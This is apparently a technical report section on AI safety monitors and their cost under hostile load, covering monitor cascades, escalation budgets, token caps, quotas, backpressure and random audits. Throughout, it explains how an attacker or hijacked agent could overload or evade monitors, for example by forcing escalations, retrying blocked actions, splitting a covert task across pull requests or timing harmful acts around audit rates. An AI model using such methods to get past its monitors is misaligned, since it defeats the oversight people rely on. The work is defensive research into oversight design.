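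A positive result would show that the model can use overload as a strategy when someone gives it a harmful goal, but not that it would acquire such a goal in ordinary use. A negative result would be weak evidence of safety if the model had recognised the test.

To detect opportunism as well, the researchers would need to record when the agent attempts the harmful act. An agent that waits for a long queue may submit exactly as many requests as an honest one, so only the timing would reveal its opportunism.

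## Monitors designed to work within a budget

An operator can prepare for heavy load by using fewer resources on each check, so that the same budget covers more checks. The usual method is a cascade, which gives only suspicious items a more thorough check. This can save most of the resources on ordinary traffic, but only if most items look harmless, and an attacker may be able to make more of them look suspicious.

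### What makes a monitor expensive

The cost formula from Pramod and colleagues counts the tokens a monitor reads and writes at every check. Its full version also includes the number of samples. A sample is one answer to the question of how suspicious an action looks, and averaging several gives a steadier score. For one transcript,

cost = r × (tokens read) + w × s × (tokens written per sample)

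where r and w are the prices of a token read and a token written, s is the number of samples, and both token counts add up every check the monitor makes. Extra samples multiply only the writing, because the monitor reads the text once and then answers several times.

A monitor that sees only the latest message reads each message once. If it sees the whole transcript so far, it rereads the earlier messages at every check, so doubling the length of the transcript roughly quadruples the reading. The table shows the cost of monitoring a transcript of 100 messages of 200 tokens each, assuming a written token costs five times as much as a read one.

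| What the monitor does | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the latest message and writes 1 token | 20,000 | 100 | 20,500 |
| Reads everything so far and writes 1 token | 1,010,000 | 100 | 1,010,500 |
| Reads everything so far and writes 100 tokens | 1,010,000 | 10,000 | 1,060,000 |
| The same, with five samples | 1,010,000 | 50,000 | 1,260,000 |
| The same, with five samples of 2,000 tokens | 1,010,000 | 1,000,000 | 6,010,000 |
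| Reads everything so far, but only at every tenth message, and writes 100 tokens | 110,000 | 1,000 | 115,000 |

Many services store the results of earlier processing (prompt caching), which makes rereading less expensive than the table suggests.

Running the monitor less often saves a lot of compute, but checking every tenth message would usually catch a prompt injection too late, because the median gap between the agent's first harmful step and the harm is two messages. Showing the monitor less of the transcript also makes it miss more attacks. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, Pramod and colleagues' monitor caught 78% of harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts when it saw only the current message, and 94% when it saw the whole transcript. For prompt injections, the figures were 82% and 99.7%.

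A monitor may not need the whole transcript, however. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that turn from their task to something harmful, and measured how often a detection came within three steps of the turn. For a language-model monitor, 59% of detections came this early when it saw the five preceding steps, and 55% when it saw all preceding steps. A fixed window also stops an agent from increasing the compute each check needs by running for longer. But the monitor may miss harm spread over many steps. Pramod and colleagues cite a study in which an agent split a covert task across several pull requests, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious behaviour caught it.

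Using a smaller model also saves money, since prices per token differ by about a factor of ten. On prompt injections, Pramod and colleagues' monitor scored a harmful transcript above a harmless one 98% of the time with a model of 27 billion parameters, but 81% of the time with one of 2 billion.

### How a cascade reaches a verdict

A cascade tries to get most of the large model's accuracy at a price closer to the small one's. It handles each item in four steps:

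1. A probe or a set of rules scores the item. A probe takes very little computation, because it reads activations that the monitored model has already produced.
2. A deferral rule decides whether that score is good enough or a costlier model should look at the item.
3. If the rule escalates the item, the costlier model gives its own score.
4. The system merges the two scores. It may keep only the second one or take the average.

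If the probe scores an item 0.2 and the more expensive model scores it 0.9, the merged score is 0.9 under the first method and 0.55 under the second, which averages the two. Averaging limits the damage when the more expensive model is wrong, but it also weakens that model's corrections when they are right.

The average cost per item is

first check's cost + (share escalated × second check's cost)

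so a cascade with an almost free first check that escalates 8% of items costs about 8% as much as running the second check on everything, if the escalated items are of average length.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has used probes to screen requests to Gemini, its main language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

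One study compared two rules for deciding which prompts a probe should pass to a language model. The simpler rule escalates every prompt whose score is within a fixed distance of the threshold between "harmless" and "harmful". The second rule sets the two edges of this band separately, by trying many pairs on validation data and keeping those that give the lowest error for their cost. This can move the band towards the side where the language model helps most, and it accounts for some prompts costing much more to check than others.

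The probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models. The table compares some of the monitors when each was used alone. The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Overall error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed when rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
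| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13% | 34% |
| The probe chosen for further tests | 2.64% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55% | 42% |
| A simple linear probe | 6.18% | 99% | 48% |

The chosen probe combined with Flash had a lower overall error than either had alone, and it escalated about 8% of prompts to Flash. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade of this kind beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same, escalating 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on all of them. The reported cost is probably lower because the cascade mostly escalated short prompts, while the long ones in these tests ran to around a million tokens.

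Escalating more prompts to Flash reduced the error only up to a point. After that the error rose again, because Flash was replacing the probe's correct classifications with wrong ones.

The evidence that the cascade is more accurate is weak. The error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings compared, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the apparent ranking. The saving is much better established, because a gap of four orders of magnitude in running cost doesn't depend on small differences in error.

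A low overall error is also weak evidence that a monitor will catch determined attackers. The chosen probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model rewrote as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not much reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor.

### Escalating where a second opinion helps

Both of these rules escalate items when the probe is unsure. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, argue that this is the wrong test, because the costlier model may be unsure too, or wrong. They define the value of escalating an item as

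(probability the costlier model gives the correct answer) − (probability the probe gives it)

A positive value means the second opinion would improve the verdict. Nobody knows the correct answer when an item arrives, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict this value from the model's activations. The cascade escalates an item when the prediction exceeds a threshold.

In one example, the probe correctly scored a question about a wrist scan as low-stakes, at 0.05. The old rule would have escalated it to a model that wrongly scored it near 1. In another, the probe misclassified a user's question about how to damage someone's car, with high confidence. The old rule did not escalate the question because of that high confidence, but the new rule did.

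An operator can set the threshold with either of two goals. One is the best detection within a budget, for instance escalating at most 30% of items. The other is the least escalation that still reaches a required performance, such as 80% accuracy. For the budget, the guarantee has the form

P(true escalation rate ≤ budget) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted chance of failure, 10% in the experiments. The probability refers to the luck of the draw in choosing the calibration data, the past items used to set the threshold. A threshold that escalates 29% of a sample might escalate 31% of all traffic, so the method demands a margin. With 1,000 calibration items and a 30% budget, a threshold passes the statistical test only if it escalates about 280 or fewer. The method starts with the most cautious threshold, tests more permissive ones in order, and stops at the first failure. It then chooses the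 one that performed best on separate data.

Pona and colleagues tested the cascade on recognising high-stakes conversations, using clinical notes, doctor–patient dialogues, online harm and tool use. They compared it with an earlier method that collects a batch of items and escalates a fixed number of the most uncertain ones. At a budget of 35%, the cascade was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the earlier method with a strong second model and 6.6 points more accurate with a weak one. With the weak model, it also escalated only about 35% of items even when the budget allowed 80%.

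The budget guarantee held across 500 random splits of the data. With the strong model and a 30% budget, the full method exceeded its budget in 3% of trials, below the 10% that the guarantee allows.

Guaranteeing performance was harder. When the operator required 80% accuracy, the method found an acceptable threshold in only 66% of trials, and in 5.6% of all trials it returned a threshold that missed the target. Accepting any threshold that reached 80% on the calibration data nearly always produced one, but it missed the target in 43.6% of trials. The safer method also escalated 45% of items, compared with 21% for the simpler one.

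### When hostile traffic breaks the guarantee

Both guarantees assume that future items come from the same distribution as the calibration data. An attacker has no reason to respect that assumption. Suppose a threshold escalates 30% of ordinary traffic, and an attacker contributes a share q of all items, every one of which gets escalated. The escalation rate becomes

0.30 × (1 − q) + q

which is 37% when the attacker sends a tenth of the traffic and 65% when the attacker sends half. The δ of 10% gives no protection here, because it covers an unlucky sample of past traffic and not a change in the traffic itself. Pona and colleagues' 500 trials could not reveal this problem, since each one took its calibration and evaluation items from the same pool.

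A performance guarantee can fail even when nobody floods the monitor. An average accuracy of 80% allows errors on one item in five, and an attacker who finds a kind of harmful item that the cascade gets wrong can send only that kind. A change in traffic can also make a probe miss far more attacks. In the Gemini results, a probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% of those in very long ones.

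Recalibrating on recent traffic would bring the escalation rate back within the budget, but it could make detection worse. If the new calibration data include the attacker's items, the threshold has to rise to keep those items from using up the budget. Genuinely harmful items that scored just above the old threshold would then no longer be escalated.

The older batch method has an advantage here because it always escalates the same number of items, so no traffic can push it over budget. Decoys could still take the places of harmful items, however. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* gives up the fixed quota so it can decide on each item as it arrives.

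An attacker would still need to know what makes an item escalate, or find out by trial and error. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) reports that adversarial attacks can cause cascades of language models to fail, so operators should not assume that attackers can't find out.

### How StepShield's cascade saved 74%

Felicia and colleagues' cascade shows how large the saving and the possible surge can be. Its first stage checks each of an agent's steps against 847 text patterns associated with security problems, which costs essentially nothing, and gives the step a confidence score between 0 and 1. The cascade accepts the first stage's result if the score is 0.40 or lower, or 0.80 or higher. It sends steps with scores in between to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini.

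The patterns handled 74.2% of steps, so the cascade used the language model for only 25.8%. This reduced the cost of 1,000 steps from $0.30 to about $0.077. If hostile traffic made every step escalate to the language model, the cost would return to $0.30, about 3.9 times the normal amount.

Felicia and colleagues describe the savings as robust to the threat environment, because they hardly changed with the share of agents that misbehaved.

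| Share of runs with a misbehaving agent | Steps escalated | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1% | 74.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 74.5% |
| 8.1% | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| 15% | 26.4% | 73.6% |
| 20% | 26.9% | 73.1% |

This test did not include attempts to force escalation. The misbehaving agents stole data, deleted files or gave themselves extra privileges, but nobody designed their steps to land in the uncertain band. The table implies that about 25% of steps escalated in harmless runs and about 34% in harmful ones, so even if every run had been harmful, the cost would have risen by only about a third. An attacker who aimed for the uncertain band could raise the cost much more without doing anything harmful. Felicia and colleagues attribute the escalation rate to the complexity of harmless code, which an attacker could imitate.

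The saving also came with a loss of quality, as the cascade did far worse than the language model alone on 216 runs built from incidents that the designers had not used in development.

| | Cascade | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 75.9% | 95.4% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Detections within three steps of the first harmful one | 40% | 89% |

At those rates, using the cascade instead of the language model on 1,000 harmless runs of average length would save $2.83 in computation and produce 388 extra false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would add about 32 hours of work. But this comparison depends heavily on the test set. On a larger set built from the same incidents as the patterns, the cascade's false alarm rate was 25.8%, lower than the language model's 36.4%.

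Much of the problem comes from letting the patterns make the final decision, whether they classify a step as safe or dangerous. When they classify a harmless step as dangerous with high confidence, the language model never reviews it and so can't correct the mistake.

### Anthropic's classifiers for misuse

Anthropic's cascade for detecting misuse avoids this because its first stage can only clear an exchange or escalate it, not refuse a request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) explains that many false alarms are then acceptable at the first stage, so a smaller model is good enough for it.

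The system looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help it would normally refuse, in this case with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An older version added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. It checked requests and answers separately, and attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question through harmless text or by having the model answer in code words.

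Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the check on requests with a monitor that reads each answer together with the request. It had about half as many serious failures per attempted attack, but cost 50% more than the old system. They then made it cheaper in two stages:

- A cascade of two language models, the first about a third of the size of the second, cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. About 10% of traffic went on to the second model. Newer models and better software account for much of this reduction.
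- A probe then took over the first stage, and the second stage combined a probe with a language model. This cut the cost by another factor of eight, for a total of more than 40.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system still uses about 1% as much computation as the model itself. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or about 500 per million, compared with 3,800 refusals per million at the old rate.

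The savings did not obviously weaken detection. People paid to attack the final system spent over 1,700 hours on it, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. The system also had the lowest rate of serious failures of any version tested. Part of the reason may be that the probe and the language model detect different things, since combining them worked better than using either alone.

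This is much better evidence about hostile traffic than Google's or StepShield's, because people were trying to defeat the monitor. But they were trying to get dangerous answers past it, not to increase its workload. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of the two-model version to escalate the vast majority of known attacks. Someone who only wanted to increase the workload could presumably send requests that resemble old jailbreaks, whether or not they still work.

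### Claude Code's monitor and its fallback

Claude Code's monitor uses the same model for both stages, a quick check followed by written reasoning. Both stages receive the same input except for the final instruction. According to Anthropic, this lets the second stage reuse nearly all of the computation the first used to read the transcript.

Of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, the quick check missed 1.8% and the full sequence missed 5.7%. The full sequence missed more because its written reasoning can overturn a block but can't add one. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

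Apollo Research, an AI safety company hired by Anthropic, has since tested the monitor by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the monitor more information about the project it was protecting. In August 2026, Anthropic also stopped charging users on several subscription plans for the monitor's tokens, so it now pays if someone makes the monitor use more tokens.

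According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code pauses automatic approval when the agent reaches three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Automatic approval resumes once the user approves the action that Claude Code asks about. Users cannot change either limit.

An honest agent would seldom reach the limit of twenty through unrelated false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 tool calls on average. Three false alarms in a row are more likely than that rate suggests, because agents often retry nearly the same action.

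The limits also reduce the number of chances a hijacked agent gets. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of passing, the chance of at least one success would be 20% with three attempts and 77% with twenty. Real attempts resemble one another, so later ones probably raise the agent's chances by less than this.

After the third block in an ordinary session, the decision passes to a person, who may be a worse judge than the monitor, since Anthropic's testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands than it did. When nobody was present, Claude Code originally ended the process after the third block. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so a hijacked agent can keep trying.

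Anthropic's servers now review actions for many Claude Code sessions. If a review times out or returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, so slowing the monitor should not let an action through. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can stop the agent's turn.

### The cost of a surge in escalations

The possible increase in a cascade's cost depends on how the two checks compare. If an attacker makes every item escalate, cost rises by a factor of

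(first + second) / (first + normal share escalated × second)

where "first" and "second" are the costs of the two checks. The attacker may not need to go that far, because the costlier monitor fails as soon as its own capacity runs out. The last column of the table shows what share of all traffic would have to be hostile to overload a second stage that can handle 50% more than its normal work, if all hostile items escalate and items are of similar length.

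| Cascade | Normally escalated | Cost if everything escalates | Hostile share that overloads the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felicia and colleagues: patterns, then a language model | 25.8% | 3.9× | 17% |
| Cunningham and colleagues: small model, then a larger one | 10% | 3.1× | 6% |
| Anthropic: Claude Code's quick check, then reasoning | 8.5% | 1.3× | 5% |
| Kramár and colleagues: probe, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 12× to 50× | 4% |

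The figure of 1.3 for Claude Code is based on the earlier example of a monitor that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500, and on the assumption that reused text costs a tenth of the normal price. The total cost rises so little because the quick check already accounts for most of the cost of reading, though delay would grow more. The range for Gemini depends on whether an attacker can escalate only prompts of average length or very long ones too.

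A cascade that normally escalates very little is the easiest to overload, because its operator has bought the least capacity for the second stage. The operator could buy enough capacity to run the more expensive second monitor on everything, but most of it would usually sit idle, and much of the saving from using a cascade would be lost. The alternative is to limit how many escalations any one source can cause.

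Better first checks would leave fewer decisions to the second stage. Anthropic found in 2025 that a monitor requiring one extra layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to computation, though it warned that attackers had not yet tried to adapt to the monitor. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) reuses a small module that many recent models already have, which drafts tokens ahead of the main model to speed up its writing. With a little training, the module also works as a monitor, with negligible overhead. In tests on unsafe prompts in several languages, it matched or beat specialised monitors with 8 billion parameters.

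Operators can also run many of these checks at once. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) built monitors that each combine about four features of a model's activations with a few logical operations. Running 1,000 of them together reduced the model's speed by 2% to 3%. Like other probes, they would be hard for an attacker to exhaust.

However, these monitors averaged about 80% accuracy across 24 tasks. If one wrongly flagged 20% of harmless actions, an organisation whose agents take a million actions a day would still need a more expensive monitor or a person to resolve about 200,000 false alarms daily.

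## Limits that hold under hostile load

Cascades and monitors that use less compute let a fixed budget cover more ordinary traffic, but an attacker can choose inputs that take more work. A hard cap is a limit on work that the system enforces regardless of the input, so it can limit the work done per check, session or hour even if nobody recognises the attack.

Detectors cannot offer such a guarantee, because attackers adapt to them. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied the image-recognition cascade described earlier, where slight changes to images made a small model pass almost all of them to a larger one. They tried twelve ways of cleaning the images first. When the attacker ignored the cleaning, the best method cut the share of escalated images to 85.6%. When the attacker accounted for it, the share returned to at least 99.8% for all twelve methods.

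Gu and colleagues point out in their survey of latency attacks that a cap has no error rate for an attacker to exploit, because it doesn't classify anything. The drawback is that it also restricts legitimate users whose work exceeds it. The operator decides how many users that affects by choosing where to set the cap.

### Caps on what enters a stage and what leaves it

A cap protects a stage only if it limits the work that stage does. The object detector discussed earlier compares its proposed boxes to remove duplicates. In one test described in the survey, four attacks left 152 to 300 boxes after the comparison. Lowering the detector's maximum from 300 to 10 left only 6 to 8. But the software applied this maximum after comparing the boxes, so the cap protected only later stages, and the comparison may have taken as long as before. To limit the comparison's work, the cap would have to apply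 to the boxes that enter it.

The best evidence for caps on entry comes from software that tracks objects between video frames. A defence called TrackShield limits how many objects enter each matching step, and 99% of normal cases fall below its limits. Under attack, these limits alone cut tracking time from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. But in a different tracker, an earlier step that the limits don't cover took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds that tracking needed under attack.

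A monitor can have the same gap. A limit on the alerts it may raise each hour protects the reviewers, but the monitor still has to read everything. A limit on the tokens it writes bounds the computation for writing, since each token takes one step, but not the computation for reading. The monitor in the earlier example reads 10,000 tokens at one unit each and writes at five units per token, so with a cap of 1,000 written tokens, a check uses at most 15,000 units. If an agent produces a transcript of 200,000 tokens, the same check can use 205,000 units without exceeding the cap.

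The operator therefore has to limit the input as well. Cutting off a long transcript would let an agent push a harmful action out of view, so it is safer to hold the action, or read the transcript in pieces and count each piece against the agent's allowance.

### Four ways to shorten a monitor's reasoning

An operator can limit a monitor's reasoning with an enforced cap, a statistical stopping rule, training or a written instruction, but these methods offer very different guarantees.

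| Control | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Enforced token cap | A maximum number of written tokens for any input |
| Statistical stopping rule | A limit on errors from stopping early, for inputs like those used to set the rule |
| Training for brevity | Nothing for a new input, though reasoning is shorter on tested ones |
| Instruction to be brief | Nothing |

An instruction to the model is the weakest limit because the model may not follow it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to solve school mathematics problems within a set number of reasoning tokens. The model averaged 433 tokens when asked to stay under 256, and 735 when asked to stay under 1,024. The length seemed to depend more on the problem than on the requested limit.

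The survey cites a training method that cut the average length of reasoning on similar problems from 741 to 225 tokens, while accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. But nobody had tested the method against an attacker trying to make the reasoning longer.

In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) use a statistical rule with two thresholds to stop a model's reasoning when more of it seems unlikely to help. The model stops when its confidence in an answer is high enough, or when its confidence is not rising on schedule, which suggests that it will not solve the problem. They choose the thresholds using problems with known answers, so that the error rate from stopping early should stay below a target.

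This bounds mistakes but doesn't limit how many tokens the model uses. It also assumes that future inputs resemble the ones used to choose the thresholds, as the guarantees for cascades did. An input that raised the model's confidence just fast enough could keep it reasoning until it reached a separate maximum.

An enforced cap needs no cooperation from the model, because the software stops generation at the limit. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) tested a gentler version, in which the software inserted an end-of-reasoning marker when the reasoning reached its limit, and the model used its remaining tokens to write an answer. Three of the smaller models did better with a suitable limit than with none, but no single limit suited every model. Reserving tokens in this way would help a monitor by leaving it at least enough room to write a verdict.

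### What caps cost difficult cases

A cap does little harm when normal work has a natural maximum well below it. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) gave three models a cap of 65,536 tokens. Only 31 of 45,000 responses reached it, and at least 25 of those ended in exact repetition. Halving the cap would have cut off seven correct answers. But a cap that high leaves an attacker room to make responses much longer than normal, because 99% of responses from even the wordiest model ended below 22,804 tokens.

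A tight token cap can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lowered a model's cap from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 on a set of tests that included competition mathematics. This cut off 93% of the responses, and accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%. Versions of the model trained to be brief used about as many tokens as the capped model but stayed within 1.4 points of the original accuracy. It therefore makes sense to train a monitor to be brief and then enforce a cap somewhat above its new normal length.

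The overall accuracy under a cap is

(share finished × accuracy when finished) + (share cut off × accuracy when cut off)

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, with a cap of 512 tokens, a model was right on 99.0% of the school mathematics problems it finished and 31.8% of those it did not. At those rates, if a similar cap cut off one check in ten, overall accuracy would still be about 92%, but most of the errors would fall on the cases that needed the most thought. Some of those errors would probably have occurred without the cap too.

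Reasoning that is cut short can be worse than none. When *Broken Chains* (2026) halved the token budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% of answers right with its reasoning cut short and 53% with no reasoning. Grok, however, kept 80% to 90% accuracy with only 30% of its budget. A low token limit can also leave replies empty. In one group of tests in *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), 36% to 50% of replies were empty with a limit of 1,536 tokens, compared with 2% to 5% with a limit of 4,096 and one longer retry.

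An operator should therefore test the model at the cap they have chosen and treat a check that reaches the cap as unfinished. Whether an attacker gains anything by forcing a check to the cap depends on whether the system fails open or closed.

### Why separate limits do not add up

An attacker can stay within every local limit and still use far more than the system can handle. Suppose a monitor normally writes 500 tokens per check and checks 30 actions per session, and a user runs two sessions a day. The limits are 1,000 tokens per check, 200 actions per session and 20 sessions a day. Each limit looks reasonable on its own, but together they let one user consume 4 million tokens a day instead of 30,000, about 133 times the normal amount.

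*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) observed that limits on tokens and tool calls per session bounded worst-case resource use, but that attacks adapted to use as much of the allowance as they could. A system with a thousand sessions therefore needs either enough capacity for a thousand full allowances or a limit on total use across sessions.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) combines several limits for AI agents. Its strictest settings allow 8,000 input tokens per turn, 20,000 per session and ten tool calls, and end the session once its cost passes five cents. The cost limit stops later calls but not the one that exceeded it, so if many calls start at the same moment, the total can far exceed five cents.

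Reserving resources in advance avoids the overshoot. In *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), the software running a group of agents takes each task's allowance from a shared pool before the task starts, and counts work still in progress against the total. An agent cannot get a new allowance by retrying, restarting or changing its name. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) similarly ties the budget to the agent's owner, so an agent that creates ten helpers shares one allowance with them.

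The same design makes repeated requests for extra permissions more expensive, including refused ones. Each request multiplies the usual cost by

1 + λ × (sum of 2^(−t/T) over earlier requests)

where t is the time since each earlier request, T is the time in which its effect halves, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a sixth request straight after five others costs six times as much as the first. After a pause of T, it costs 3.5 times as much. If the budget cannot support a request, the system asks the owner, so a flood could still reach a person unless those questions have a limit as well.

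### The Bounded Escalation study

The defence in *GateDrain*, Bounded Escalation, limits how many items reach a slower second check. In the simulated service, a small model processes an image in 1.3 milliseconds and a large one takes 27.4, so the large model can handle about 36.5 images a second. Fifty users each send one image a second. Normally 46% of images escalate to the large model, which keeps it busy 63% of the time.

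If half the users make all their images escalate, the large model receives 36.5 images a second, exactly its capacity, even though nobody sends extra requests. The 99th-percentile completion time for ordinary users' escalated requests rises from about 0.17 to 1.74 seconds. An attacker who can choose images does not need to alter them, because there is a 99% chance that at least one of eight ordinary images picked at random would escalate.

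Bounded Escalation has four parts:

- Each source has a quota of 0.69 escalations a second, which is 1.5 times the normal rate, and can save up at most five.
- Users without an account can join the large model's queue only while fewer than 32 of its 64 places are full. The rest is reserved for users with accounts.
- The large model serves waiting users with accounts first.
- An optional global limit admits about 15 escalations a second from all users without accounts together, after an initial burst of up to 20.

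When the system refuses an escalation, the user gets the small model's answer.

The quotas count escalations because escalations use up the large model's capacity. A limit on requests would also count the many images that the small model settles by itself. *Big Bird* (2025), a study of privacy budgets in web browsers, found the same problem with limiting calls. Calls often consumed no budget, so any fixed limit on them either blocked legitimate use or was loose enough for an attacker to stay under it.

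The main test split 25 hostile users into 250 identities. Each sent few escalations, but together they sent 25 a second.

| Defence | 99% of requests finish within: users with accounts | 99% of requests finish within: all ordinary users | Legitimate escalations refused: users without accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Quotas per source | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
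| Reserved capacity | 886 ms | 878 ms | 1.9% |
| Priority for accounts | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| All three | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All three and the global limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Quotas failed because an attacker with more identities gets more quotas. Each identity can have at most 5 + 0.69 × 60 ≈ 46 escalations admitted in one minute. For 250 identities that is about 11,600, but the large model can process only 2,190. With only 25 attacking identities, quotas alone cut the delay for users with accounts to 252 milliseconds.

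The global limit holds regardless of the number of identities, but it does not distinguish hostile escalations from legitimate ones. Users without accounts sent about 31 escalations a second, 25 of them hostile, and the limit admitted 15. At those rates, about half of everyone's requests should be refused, and the observed share was almost exactly that. By the same arithmetic, a flood twice as large would cause about 73% of legitimate escalations to be refused. The times in the table exclude refused requests, so the 85 milliseconds applies only to admitted ones.

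The global limit produced most of the improvement for ordinary users as a whole. Used alone, it brought the figure down to 94 milliseconds, compared with 87 for the full defence in the same set of runs. The other parts matter when the operator sets the global limit too high. With a limit of 32 a second, 99% of requests from users with accounts finished within 76 milliseconds under the full defence, compared with 1,623 milliseconds under the global limit alone.

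The study is indirect evidence about AI oversight, because it concerned images and simulated the queue with measured processing times and a single processor. It also assumed that no attacker had an account. Most AI agents have one, whether they belong to a paying customer or to the developer, so giving account holders priority is less useful against them. Quotas may work better for oversight than they did in the study, because a company controls how many identities its own agents have. To limit a misaligned model that runs in many sessions, the quota would have to cover all its sessions combined.

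A refused escalation is also more serious in oversight than in image recognition. If the system accepts the first monitor's answer, an attacker can remove the second check from about half of the doubtful actions. If it holds those actions instead, legitimate work stops.

### Making agents wait for their checks

Backpressure means that an agent may not act faster than its actions are checked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends it for human review. When the load exceeds the reviewers' capacity, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The paper does not test this recommendation.

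Backpressure caps the number of actions waiting for review. Suppose 50 agents each propose six actions an hour to a reviewer who can clear 12. Without backpressure, the backlog grows by 288 actions every hour. If each agent has to wait for a decision on its last action before proposing another, the backlog can never exceed 50, and no action waits more than about four hours. The number of agents also needs a limit, because an agent could otherwise get around the rule by starting others.

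The drawback is lost working time. The figures in the table are calculated for an agent that needs ten seconds to produce each action. In the last column, the agent may work a few actions ahead while the checks continue, so the slower of the two determines the overall speed.

| Time per check | Actions an hour if the agent waits each time | Actions an hour if it may work ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 360 | 360 |
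| 2 seconds | 300 | 360 |
| 14 seconds | 150 | 257 |
| 5 minutes (a person) | 12 | 12 |

An attack that made a two-second check take seven times as long would halve the speed of an agent that waits for every check. Letting the agent continue before the check finishes recovers some of the lost speed, but this suits only actions that the user can undo. Against a typical prompt injection, even letting the agent get three actions ahead of the check could be too much.

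Backpressure also removes much of an agent's reason to flood its overseers. No action can go ahead unchecked, so extra actions would only delay the harmful one. An outsider who wants to stop the work still benefits from flooding. If many agents share one queue, one slow agent can also hold up the others, though giving each agent its own turn reduces this problem.

Another option is to charge for checks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that hiring reviewers increases capacity linearly at best, while submissions can grow exponentially, and proposes putting a price on review capacity. This would discourage careless submissions, but a wealthy attacker could pay. DataFusion instead rations reviewers' time by limiting each contributor to three open pull requests.

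### Random audits

An auditor who picks items at random gives an attacker no ranking to manipulate. If the auditor checks a share r of all items and recognises a harmful one with probability s, the chance of catching at least one of n harmful acts is

1 − (1 − r × s)^n

If an auditor checks 5% of items (r = 0.05) with 80% sensitivity (s = 0.8), a single harmful act has an r × s = 4% chance of discovery. For 20 acts, the chance that the auditor finds at least one is 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%.

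| Share of items audited | 1 harmful act | 20 acts | 100 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 15% | 55% |
| 5% | 4% | 56% | 98% |
| 20% | 16% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

Random audits suit harm that has to be repeated, such as taking a little data each day or putting many small flaws into a program. One discovery can lead the auditor to look at everything else the same agent did. Random audits are a poor defence against one catastrophic act. If the auditor checks 5% of items, such an act escapes notice 96% of the time, and any discovery comes after the damage. The auditor would need to check 62.5% of all items to have a 50% chance of finding it.

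*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the problem of researchers no longer understanding the work their AI systems produce. If a quarter of audits would reveal a failure, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. When failures are rarer, the paper recommends relying more on warning signs to choose what to audit.

The formula assumes that each act gives the auditor an independent chance of detecting harm. But an auditor who overlooks one kind of harm may overlook it every time. Suppose 80% sensitivity means that the auditor always recognises four out of five kinds of harm and never recognises the fifth. An attacker who picks one kind at random and repeats it then has a 51% chance of being discovered after 20 acts, and that chance never rises above 80%.

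An attacker who knows the audit rate can also plan around it. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) models an attacker who attacks as often as they can while keeping the risk of discovery acceptable. At r × s = 0.04, someone willing to accept a 10% risk could commit two acts but not three, so the audit would limit the harm even if it caught no one.

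*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favours better detection and targeting over more auditors, partly because automated checks can improve detection at almost no extra cost. In the formula, however, the audit rate r and the sensitivity s count equally, and s has less room to grow. Perfect sensitivity would raise the chance of catching one act from 4% to only 5%, while doubling the number of audits would raise it to 8%.

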